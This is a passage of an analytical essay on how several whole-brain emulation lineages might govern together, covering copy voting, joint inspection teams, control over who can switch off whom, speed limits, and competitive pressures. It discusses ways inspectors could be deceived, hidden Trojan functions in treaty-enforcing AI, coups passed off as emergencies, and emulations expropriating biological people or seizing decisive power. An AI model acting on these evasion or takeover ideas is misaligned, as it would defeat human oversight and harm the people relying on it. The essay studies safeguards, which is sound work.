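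Operators could partly measure this shared risk before giving any emulation authority, by putting all nine through the same staged temptations and counting how often each pair fails the same one. If each emulation fails 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, any given pair will fail together in 1 per cent of the tests. If half the risk is shared, the figure will be about 5 per cent. A high figure would be a clear warning against relying on those nine, but a low one would be weaker evidence in their favour, because the tests might not include a temptation that all nine would fail.

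## How many emulations could govern together

Nine emulations who passed such tests would still need rules for governing together. One could multiply its votes by copying itself, hide a workforce on an unregistered computer, switch off a colleague whose machine it owned, or carry out a plan before slower members had time to meet. People have proposed rules for all of these problems, but each rule has a weakness.

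### Votes for copies

If every running copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most hardware would win elections. Suppose a country has emulated 100 people and is running one copy each of 99 of them and 901 copies of the hundredth. The hundredth person's copies would have 90 per cent of the emulations' votes. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds.

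One writer on uploading proposes giving each scanned person one vote, however many copies of them exist. If the scan destroys the brain, the emulation inherits the vote, and if the original survives, the original and all the copies share it. The lineage with 901 copies would then have 1 per cent of the votes. A participant in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulations, suggested dividing votes in a similar way. The total would stay constant, so the balance of votes would change only when somebody changed their mind.

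Splitting one vote among an emulation's copies works well on the day of copying, when they still agree, but less well after they have spent a subjective century apart. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that a typical emulation would run about 1,000 times as fast as a person and so live through that century in about a month. If the 901 copies spent that month in different jobs, they might disagree about every issue in the next election. Each would still have only 1/901 of a vote, while an emulation that had never been copied would have a full vote.

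Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, discussed whether copies should count as one person. Hanson leaned towards counting them separately because they would diverge quickly, though he thought nobody should be very confident about this. James Hughes, a bioethicist, agreed, but made an exception for copies linked so closely that they never became separate selves.

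One compromise is to give each copy a full vote once it has had time to become a different person. In *Ideas wanted*, one participant compared this to raising children, who learn their parents' values but can't vote until they are 18. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 18 subjective years in less than a week, and 18 calendar years would feel to it like 18,000. The government could instead test how far the copies had diverged, but participants expected people to cheat, or to design copies that never diverged. A lineage could also teach its copies to answer the test differently and then vote alike.

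Hughes suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. The lineage with 901 copies would control the second chamber and have 1 per cent of the votes in the first. It could block any new law but couldn't pass one alone, and the other 99 lineages couldn't pass one without it. This would protect each side from new laws it opposed, but existing laws would be very hard to repeal, including any that treated copies badly.

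The proposal to count originals would also divide human rights among the copies. A government can divide a vote, but 1/901 of a right not to be tortured gives a copy no useful protection. Sharing a vote also gives copies a motive to murder each other, because the last survivor would have the whole vote. It would be safer to give each lineage one vote and every copy full human rights.

This rule would strongly favor biological people. If a few dozen lineages filled almost every job, as Hanson once thought possible, they would have a few dozen votes against about eight billion. But those lineages would also run the power stations and the armies. They would have to accept losing elections that they could easily overturn by force, unless somebody could stop them.

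### Inspectors from rival lineages

Any rule about copies depends on knowing which minds exist, and Hanson gave an example of how tempting it would be to hide them. Suppose running an emulation costs $1 a year, but the law sets a minimum wage of $100. An emulation called John wants to start a business with 10,000 employees, who would legally cost him $1 million a year. If he secretly used 10,000 copies of himself instead, he would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies wouldn't complain.

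Hanson thought that stopping John might require inspectors to examine every computer that could run an emulation efficiently. The law would also have to apply everywhere, or John could move abroad, so Hanson concluded that it would require global governance. Hughes agreed, though he disagreed with Hanson about much else.

Rival powers would be reluctant to admit such inspectors, since anyone who can find a hidden workforce can also find military secrets. To address this, Shulman proposed a joint team of inspectors, made up of copies from each lineage in a ruling coalition. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and all the coalition's members can check the feeds through which it sees the outside world. It looks for treaty violations in every member's territory, and each inspector has an independent way to alert the world. Messages have to be public and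 short, which leaves little room for codes. The inspectors regularly return to a saved state and forget what they have seen, so they can't later use it to plan an attack.

To hide a violation, a country would have to win over every inspector on the team, not just a majority, because one honest inspector is enough to raise the alarm. If each of five inspectors independently had a 10 per cent chance of ignoring a violation, all five would ignore it once in 100,000 times. But if each also raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of inspections, the team would make a false accusation in about 5 per cent of them. A second team could check every accusation before anyone acted on it.

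Forgetting also makes the inspectors less effective. A country that moved a few hundred chips a month into a secret data centre might look innocent at every visit. The team could keep detailed records, but a spy could steal them. Publishing a few agreed totals, such as the number of chips in each building, might be enough.

The computer that runs the team is a more serious weakness. If it belongs to the country under inspection, that country can pause the inspectors while trucks remove the evidence, or show them a simulated data centre. It can also copy the team and practise deceiving the copies. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then exploit them against the whole lineage. Regular resets make this easier, because the same inspectors return each time with no memory of earlier tricks.

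The coalition would therefore have to guard the hardware as well as the software. Each team could travel with its own sealed computer, or work in a building with guards from every member. The coalition would also need chips that nobody had secretly altered. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce agreements. If two rivals build one together, the less skilled party may miss a hidden function, or Trojan horse, that the other has added. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled party could design the system and the more skilled one inspect it, although the less skilled party may not be able to design a good enough system.

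Shulman's teams avoid part of this difficulty because each lineage contributes a mind it already trusts, so nobody has to design a new one. But a rival could still hide something in the code or the chips, so all the members would need to examine the code and watch at least some of the chips being made.

With current technology, human inspectors would be far cheaper than emulated ones. If one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 of today's AI chips, a team of five needs 50,000 to 200,000. Hidden emulations would need just as many chips each, so John's 10,000 copies would need at least 100 million, more than the world has. Inspection would therefore be easiest in the early years and much harder once an emulation could run on a few dozen chips.

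### Who can switch off whom

Even if inspectors find every emulation, whoever owns a machine can still pause, copy or delete the minds on it. Giulio Prisco, who commented on the debate between Hanson and Hughes, imagined waking from a brain scan as a slave in a data-processing farm. He would be chained to a virtual chair that glowed white hot whenever he slowed down, and millions of his copies might be suffering the same thing. He thought today's copy-protection software for films and music might develop into protection for uploads, but he expected hackers to get around it.

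A critic in the 2025 debate about uploading feared that people would run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they liked to them, undetected. The critic doubted that a government would protect these emulations for long. In modern democracies, officials have to consider the public partly because the public could overthrow them. Emulations on private servers couldn't do that, so over time the law would come to serve people with more influence.

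The proposer replied that nobody could predict such a world in detail, and that many people would work on a plan once uploading looked practical. The proposer also hoped that more than ten emulations, and eventually perhaps everyone, would band together against dangerous ones, but this was in response to a different worry.

That answer is less convincing for private servers. Even ten million emulations have no allies to call on if nobody else knows about their server. The proposal works better once nearly everyone is an emulation, because voters and lawmakers then have a personal interest in how machine owners behave. Until then, emulations on private servers would depend on the sympathy of outsiders. The proposer admitted that the record of human sympathy is not encouraging, since people have passed laws against animal cruelty but also built factory farms.

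For emulations who govern, it matters most who owns their machines. Two rulers might each run on the other's machines, so that each held the other hostage. But whoever paused the other first would be safe from retaliation, so both would have a reason to strike first. It would be safer to run each ruler on machines that nobody could switch off without the consent of several other parties, and to keep backups with different owners. Every backup is another file to steal, though, and a thief could question or torture the copied ruler in private.

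Biological people will at first own the machines that run emulations, and the power to switch off a dangerous emulation may be their best protection. But the same power would let an owner rule everyone else through captive emulations. Moving governing emulations to machines that nobody can switch off would make them safe from such an owner, but biological people would lose their protection. A compromise would be to require several independent groups, some of them biological, to agree before anyone could use the switch. Bostrom and Shulman similarly recommend that several parts of society jointly supervise and control autonomous security and military forces.

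### Fast minds and slow meetings

Groups with joint control also have to react in time. If a council of biological people meets once a month, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences about 83 years between meetings.

| Calendar time | At 5 times human speed | At 260 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 weeks | 5 years | 19 years |
| 30 days | 5 months | 21 years | 82 years |
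| 1 year | 5 years | 260 years | 1,000 years |

A participant in *Ideas wanted* asked whether an emulation running at ten times human speed should have ten votes, since it would experience a government's four-year term as 40 years. Another replied that if emulations could buy speed, extra votes for speed would roughly mean giving more power to the rich.

A speed limit would reduce the difference between members more directly. Ten emulations who all run at 260 times human speed can watch one another about as closely as ten ordinary people can. But if biological people are to share in government, the limit has to stay fairly close to normal human speed. The fivefold limit of current chips would be manageable, since emulated members of a council that met once a month would experience only five months between meetings.

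Hughes wanted strong regulation to slow the transition, because he thought a very rapid one would be dangerous and undemocratic. Hanson warned that as regulation moves an economy further from its unregulated state, the incentive to evade it grows and enforcement must become more draconian. He was thinking mainly of wages, but speed limits have the same problem. If everyone else obeyed a limit of five times human speed, one hidden emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would do 200 years of thinking for every year of thinking the police did. The government could exempt the police from the limit, but then the fastest minds in the world would also have the authority to use force.

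A waiting period delays actions without slowing thought. For example, a new law might take effect 30 days after publication unless slower members objected. This would give biological people time to read the law and ask for advice, but emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the wait as about 82 years. They would be very unlikely to accept that for minor regulations, so the delay would have to apply only to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as changing the voting rules, building weapons or deleting a member of the government.

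The rule would also need an exception for attacks at computer speed. Fast members could take temporary defensive measures that would lapse unless slower members confirmed them. But plotters could claim their coup was an emergency response, and by the time the slower members met, nobody might still obey them. Waiting periods also don't prevent secret preparations, since fast plotters would have the same 82 years to plan during a 30-day delay.

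Biological people could send emulations of themselves to represent them at high speed. A delegate running at 1,000 times human speed would live for decades between conversations with the person it represented, and might no longer want the same things. Restarting delegates from a saved state every few hours would limit this drift, but they would then have to rely on written notes for any work that took longer.

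### Law or shared values

Hanson thinks people worry too much about what future minds will want and too little about the laws they will live under. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to choose a new country to live in. Most would look for one that valued their skills and kept theft and violence in check, rather than compare surveys of the residents' values. He would judge future robots by similar standards. Once robots were far more capable than people, living among them would be like retiring to another country. The retirees would mainly need their neighbours to respect their property, and would be safest if those neighbours relied on the same law among themselves.

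Hanson made a similar argument about future generations in *Chalmers Reply #2*. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems they created, would always have certain benign values. Hanson thought it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties.

This approach would make joint government easier, because nine lineages could disagree about religion, art and the purpose of life as long as they agreed about who owned what and how to settle disputes. They also wouldn't have to read one another's minds, because outsiders can check whether somebody has stolen a data centre more easily than whether they have good values.

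The main objection is that powerful minds may do better by changing the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the idea that they would take people's property whenever its value to them, minus the cost of taking it, exceeded that of anything the owners could produce with it. Biological people would then soon be at risk, since emulations could do almost any job more cheaply. *The case for AI property rights* answers that minds protected by property law have a reason not to undermine it, because their own property might be taken next.

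How well that answer works depends on whether the powerful can rob one group without endangering themselves. If a law let emulations take property only from biological people, emulations would know they were exempt. Russia, Prussia and Austria likewise could divide up Poland without giving up their own borders. A passage from *The Age of Em* that Econlib reprints argues that emulations would have more reason to hesitate before robbing retired people in general, because old emulations will retire too and be vulnerable in similar ways.

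The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed the book there, still saw a large risk. He supposed that each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating biological people. Fast emulations would live through millennia in one calendar year, so he put the chance at around 40 per cent a year, which implies about a hundred generations. He treated each generation's decision as independent, but a long tradition of respecting property might make each generation less likely to break it. The result also depends heavily on speed. At five times human speed, a generation of 25 subjective years would last five calendar years, and the chance would be about 0.1 per cent a year.

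Punishment is another problem for the law. Bostrom and Shulman point out that legal systems rely on individuals' fear of personal punishment, which would hardly deter the members of a superorganism. Courts might instead have to threaten the group's aims or punish its creators. Confiscating a tenth of a superorganism's hardware would probably deter it more than deleting a thousand of its members.

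Hanson himself noted that in a democracy, a large number of newcomers might vote to overturn the law that protects everyone else. One reader of *Prefer Law to Values* replied that the law must include effective ways to prevent anyone from centralising power. But a ban on seizing power works only if officers refuse illegal orders, which depends heavily on their values. Under law, fewer minds need good values, only those who enforce the law and those who can replace them instead of everybody, but choosing those few well becomes even more important.

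### One singleton with many members

If nine lineages could count votes, inspect every computer, control the switches and limit everyone's speed worldwide, no rival could form against them, and together they would be a singleton. Shulman wrote that scaling up his inspection teams could combine many superorganisms into a global singleton, and he thought emulations might want one to escape ruthless competition.

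A singleton with many members might not need a government. Bostrom imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed it, the rest would have a selfish reason to join, and the code could coordinate the whole world. Hanson's shared law might become a singleton of this kind if every power helped enforce it and it was detailed enough to direct their joint actions.

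Choosing between one power and many is therefore partly a matter of how to organise the top of the government. Nine lineages that share one army can't easily fight one another, but if the army ignores their votes, nobody outside the government can resist. Separate armies would avoid that danger but might lead to an arms race.

Bostrom lists several ways a world of separate states limits the damage from a bad state. Its competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, and some of its people may leave. Better technology may arrive from abroad, and more successful societies may inspire reform. People living under a bad singleton have none of these protections. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within itself to reduce the danger.

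The nine lineages could do something similar by sharing some powers and keeping others. They could inspect one another jointly and vote on common laws, while each kept enough of its own machines and defences to survive if the other eight turned against it. But the defences would have to be of little use for attack, or each lineage would again have reason to fear the others. Those defences would also make it harder for the majority to enforce the law against a member that had gone bad.

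How many emulations could take part depends on the job. Everyone could vote, since fractions of votes are easy to count. Inspection is harder to share, because each lineage that joins a team adds another mind to run and another source of false alarms. With nine inspectors instead of five, the rate of false accusations in the earlier example would rise from about 5 per cent to 9 per cent. The switches need enough keyholders to make a conspiracy difficult, but not so many that they can't act before a dangerous emulation escapes. Even a government that included everyone would have to leave inspection and the switches to small groups, which it could choose by lot from different lineages and replace often.

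## Whether a balance would last

Suppose nine lineages have reached a balance of power and keep to the rules they agreed on. They would still compete for customers, machines and land. One of them could eventually own most of the hardware without attacking anyone. Or all nine could stay equally powerful while competition slowly turned them into minds that none of them wanted to become.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this kind of result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win fights over territory between the two groups. Over thousands of years, nearly all hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or became farmers.

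### Wages at the cost of running a mind

In his *Extropy* essay, Hanson imagined an emulated contract lawyer who is indifferent to having more people like herself around. She agrees to be copied if someone else pays for it and she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy could start in debt for its own computer, as long as its wages would cover the repayments and a minimal standard of living. Lawyers who reason this way would keep making copies until wages fell to the lowest amount any one of them would accept.

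Suppose clients spend $100,000 an hour on contract work, whatever the price, and an emulated lawyer costs $10 an hour to run. If there are 1,000 lawyers, each earns $100 an hour, so a new copy brings in $90 more than it costs. With 5,000 lawyers, each earns $20, and copying is still profitable. It stops being profitable at 10,000 lawyers, when each earns only the $10 she costs to run. A biological lawyer who needed $30 an hour to live would have had to leave the profession earlier, when there were about 3,300 lawyers.

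Most people would refuse to let their copies live on so little, but this would not keep wages up for long. If the only willing lawyer insists on $12 an hour so that her copies can take holidays, wages stop falling at $12. Once a second lawyer accepts $10, the second lawyer's copies take over the work. Hanson expected investors to look for people who would accept low wages, since they would be the most likely to repay their loans. After many rounds of copying, he thought, most emulations would belong to the lineages that earned the best long-term return on copies, training and leisure. They would keep any leisure that made them more productive and give up the rest.

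When wages are this low, even a small edge in productivity lets one lineage outbid another for machines. A superorganism might do this. If one lineage does 5 per cent more work per hour, it earns $10.50 where its rival earns $10, so it can offer more rent than the rival can pay. If the standard wage were $100, both would live comfortably.

A lineage that owns its machines is in much less danger, because nobody can outbid it for them. Its disadvantage only slows its growth. Suppose two lineages start equal, but one reinvests everything it earns while the other spends some of its income on things it enjoys, so its growth rate is lower by a fraction τ. By the time the thrifty lineage has doubled n times, it is 2^(τn) times as large as the other.

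| Reduction in growth rate (τ) | Ratio after millionfold growth (20 doublings) | Ratio after trillionfold growth (40 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 2 | 4 |
| 20% | 16 | 256 |

Millionfold growth would take 300 years if the economy doubled every 15 years, and 20 months if it doubled every month. Either way, nine lineages that owned their own data centres and gave up only a few per cent of their growth could remain roughly comparable in power throughout. Competition would upset the balance much sooner if they rented their hardware, or if they gave up much more growth for the things they cared about.

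Biological people could earn almost nothing by working in such an economy, but Hanson thought most of them could still get richer. Total wealth would rise, and anyone who owned shares in firms that lent money to emulations would receive part of it. Bostrom was gloomier and pictured idle people living meagrely on their savings. *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of his book, considers that outcome unlikely as long as people have some investments, keep most of their property and don't have too many children.

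A guaranteed income would not keep emulations out of poverty unless somebody limited copying. A participant in the same discussion suggested giving each lineage a fixed share of the economy and making it support its own copies. But most emulations might still be poor. If two lineages each receive $1 million a year, and one has 10 members while the other has 100,000, more than 99.9 per cent of the emulations live on $10 a year. Another participant pointed out that less efficient lineages would have to defend their shares against more efficient ones, and doubted that anyone knew how to guarantee this without a singleton.

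### Competition and values

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways in which competition could destroy most of what people value without a war. In the first, emulations start renting modules to do parts of their thinking, such as the arithmetic for their accounts or their personal decisions. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they spread. Emulations who still do all their own thinking are less efficient and lose business to competitors. Eventually, no complete minds may be left. If the modules are not conscious, the result could be a rich and technologically advanced economy with nobody to enjoy it.

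In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only monotonous work. People enjoy jokes, games, friendship and music partly because these tastes once helped their ancestors survive and have children. Bostrom sees no guarantee that the same tastes will help anyone in an economy of emulations.

Some of these pleasures might survive as a way of showing off, much as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it. Bostrom doubts that many would. Animals often show off to attract mates, which copies don't need. An auditor could also inspect an emulation's abilities directly, which would be easier than judging them from a display such as dancing. Some kinds of display also aren't worth keeping. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

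Bostrom offers these scenarios as possibilities rather than predictions. He accepts that a mind may work best as a whole. An arithmetic module, for example, might work well only with the particular language module it developed alongside. In that case, complete minds could stay competitive. Nobody can test this yet, because it depends on how easily engineers could take an emulated mind apart.

Bostrom then considers how people could prevent such an outcome. They could try to stop ruthless minds from appearing. Checking that every copy was exact would prevent random mutations, but minds also change as they learn, and some people alive today would probably give up all their leisure to have more copies of themselves. Bostrom therefore thinks it would work better to change the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourced thinking and using the money to support complete minds.

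A single country or lineage could pass such a tax, but it would then produce less than rivals that did not. If the tax cut its growth rate by a fifth, it would be one-sixteenth the size of an untaxed rival by the time the rival had grown a millionfold. It might foresee this and repeal the tax long before then. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this kind of evolution, since a singleton has no rivals to overtake it. His argument is strong if protecting complete minds greatly slows a lineage's growth, but much weaker if it slows growth by only 1 per cent.

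### The cosmic commons

Nine lineages could also agree to respect one another's property and still race for whatever nobody owned yet. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models where such a race might lead if colonists spread from star to star and the first to reach a star could keep it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches N "seeds", ships that can found new colonies. If one in A seeds survives the journey, each colony founds N/A new colonies on average.

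At the very front of the expansion, N/A falls to 1. If it were higher, some colonists could launch earlier, with fewer seeds, and pull ahead while still increasing in number. Their descendants would form the new front, and others could overtake them in the same way. This would continue until each colony at the front founds, on average, just one new colony. By then, the colonists there value whatever it takes to stay in front. Colonists who fell behind but kept these values would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

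He assumed that colonists varied enough for this selection to work, that it had a long time to work, and that nobody could enforce property rights in unclaimed stars. *Space races* points out that his model involves short hops and therefore many generations. If ships could cross enormous distances in one journey, there would be far fewer, and competition might lead to different strategies.

Colonists could also compete as hard as they can until they are safe from rivals, and only then use their resources for what they value. Assadi credits Shulman with an early version of this argument. An instruction to do this would add almost nothing to the weight of a ship that already had to carry an AI and a library of technology. The plan depends on the colonists still wanting the same things after millions of years of competing, but they would be software, so they could check their original instructions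 against many stored copies.

Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the personalities that come to dominate a frontier depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. The same would be true on a smaller scale if emulation powers left the seabed or the Moon to whoever claimed it first.

### Hanson's defence of such lives

Hanson doubts that the resulting lives would be as bad as they seem to us. In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who reject an emulation economy to parents who disown their children. He says that foragers strongly criticised farmers, and that farmers strongly criticised industrial society. He thinks people should find out what their descendants would enjoy, be proud of and dislike about us before rejecting them. He admits that someone who did this might still reject them, and that he could not say this person was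 wrong.

Hanson also argued in the discussion that a low wage is very different from slavery. Most people in history have been poor, and most of them did not live like slaves. Emulations would work long hours, but they would feel no pain, hunger or cold unless they wanted to, and their surroundings would look luxurious to us. Someone replied that emulations who cared about luxury would lose out to those who cared only about their jobs. Hanson answered that luxurious surroundings need not distract anyone from work.

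That answer is reasonable for comforts that cost almost nothing, since a beautiful virtual office may be no more expensive to run than an ugly one. Time off is harder to defend. If an emulation earns $10 an hour and costs $10 an hour to run, taking one hour in ten off leaves it unable to pay a tenth of its costs, unless resting makes it work better. Hanson's advice also cannot help with Bostrom's unconscious modules, because they have no point of view to consider.

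His other objection is that a world could guarantee abundance for everyone only by strictly limiting population growth. Those who already existed would be rich, but many others who would have been glad to live would never exist. Limits on copying would also be hard to enforce. In *Extropy*, he predicted that if some governments banned uploads, another country would develop them, and that people might copy themselves secretly even under a world government. He preferred to tax uploads and their copies and to compensate the people they put out of work. This would slow growth less than a ban would, but a country that taxed uploads when others didn't would still fall behind them.

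### Competing with minds that are not human

Everything so far assumes the competitors remain emulations of people. A participant in the September 2025 debate about uploading asked what would happen if one organisation used only faithful emulations while another built whatever minds were most capable. The second organisation's minds might hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a person. They might also split into several personalities and rejoin, do advanced mathematics by intuition, and write complex software at the first attempt. The participant feared that the organisation willing to give up human minds would win.

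The proposer gave several answers. Governments might shut the second organisation down for making reckless modifications. Corporations might lose much of their power, and emulations might coordinate better once they were more intelligent. A small team of early emulations might take one decisive action to end the danger. Or emulations might learn to improve themselves with almost no damage to their values. Careful companies would then need only a modest initial advantage to keep most of the world's resources.

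The first two answers require somebody to make the rules and enforce them on everyone. If one small team acts decisively for the whole world, there is no balance of power, at least while it acts. Only the last answer would let faithful emulations win an open competition, and it depends on how much their caution slows them down. If careful companies start with twice as many resources but grow 1 per cent more slowly, their rivals need 100 doublings to catch up, which is probably more growth than physics allows. If they grow 10 per cent more slowly, their rivals need only ten. Even these estimates may be too optimistic, because a mind with a vastly larger working memory might make discoveries that a human mind could not make at any speed.

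The difference between the two organisations might also be less clear. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), a workshop summary, reports that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two groups that study existential risks, warned of an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that are not quite human. Tallinn asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage. He also doubted that emulation would help people keep up with AI, since little could have been done to keep horses competitive with cars.

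An operator could produce such minds by adding small random changes to the repeated selection that Shulman described. Brains can tolerate a lot of alteration, and some people function well after surgeons remove half of theirs. As with shortcuts in the emulation software, the gains would show up in tests long before some of the harm, such as a loss of compassion. A careful operator would therefore let each generation live for a year before changing it again. A rival that waited only a day would complete 365 rounds in the same time. A single operator would not have to hurry, but each of nine competing lineages would have to worry about the most impatient of the others.

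Capable nonhuman minds might even arrive before the first complete emulation. Some opponents of emulation research expect scientists to understand some parts of the brain long before others, and to fill the gaps by training their models to perform well. It is easier to measure whether a model gets the right answer than whether it thinks like a person. Such a model might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then become steadily stranger as it learned by rules that no human brain uses. AI developers could also take an emulated mouse's cortex, enlarge it and train it for their own purposes.

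Others think a map of a brain would be much less useful to AI developers, because it shows what an animal has learned but not how it learns. Scientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex already, so early maps seem fairly harmless. But an emulation that has to live and work for years needs the brain's rules for learning, so the most useful knowledge would probably come shortly before complete emulations. A company that obtained this knowledge could start building other kinds of minds before a balance among emulations had begun.

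### The second transition

Even if complete emulations came first, they might not remain the most powerful minds for long. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* proposes that something more productive would be available almost as soon as emulations were. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulations, even simplified ones, will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. In 1994, Hanson expected the upload era to end once AI could match people at a competitive cost, or once people could substantially redesign their own brains, though he thought the era might still seem long to fast emulations.

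In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated the move from emulations to artificial minds as a second transition with its own dangers. Suppose going straight to advanced AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the arrival of emulations carries a 10 per cent risk. Creating emulations first would then reduce the total risk only if the emulations cut the danger from AI to below about 22 per cent. They might do this if they used their extra thinking time to work on safety, as Salamon hoped.

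Rivalry would make that harder. The first lineage to build a much more capable artificial mind could gain the decisive advantage that the balance had kept anyone from having. Each of the nine would therefore have a reason to build one first, even if all nine would rather wait. The balance would have to last until they either agreed on how to build such a mind together or found a reliable way to stop anyone from building one alone.

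### The price of restraining competition

Assadi identifies three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defence. It is hard to see what else could. If there is a 50 per cent chance of no world government, a 50 per cent chance that coordination then fails, and a 50 per cent chance that defence is then too weak, the chance that competition decides the future is at least 12.5 per cent, assuming that neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first.

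A balance of power would work best with strong defences. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Similarly, a lineage that nobody could conquer could take as much time off as it liked and accept slower growth. But its defences would protect it just as well if it tortured its copies or built a dangerous mind.

Coordination would let the nine stop such a member without creating a government over them. Assadi discusses a proposal for countries to deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty. A deposit might prevent ordinary cheating, but it would hardly deter a lineage that expected to rule the world if it succeeded. Cheating can also be hard to detect. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write innocent-looking software for nuclear inspections that would secretly accept fake warheads as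 real. The winning program did so by changing how much of the data it analysed.

A world government could tax, inspect and forbid wherever it needed to, but it might become a tyranny, with no rival states to overtake it or inspire reform. Hanson has suggested that even a well-meaning world government might slowly decay without competitors. Bostrom thinks a singleton could interfere very little in most people's lives, but he acknowledges that creating one could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

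The nine lineages would face this choice whenever they decided how many votes were needed to ban a dangerous kind of mind. If all nine had to agree, a single reckless lineage could block the ban. If five votes were enough, four reckless lineages could not stop it. But a majority that can enforce its bans everywhere can also enforce anything else it wants, and if all nine shared a flaw, that majority could become the tyrant that a balance of power was meant to prevent.
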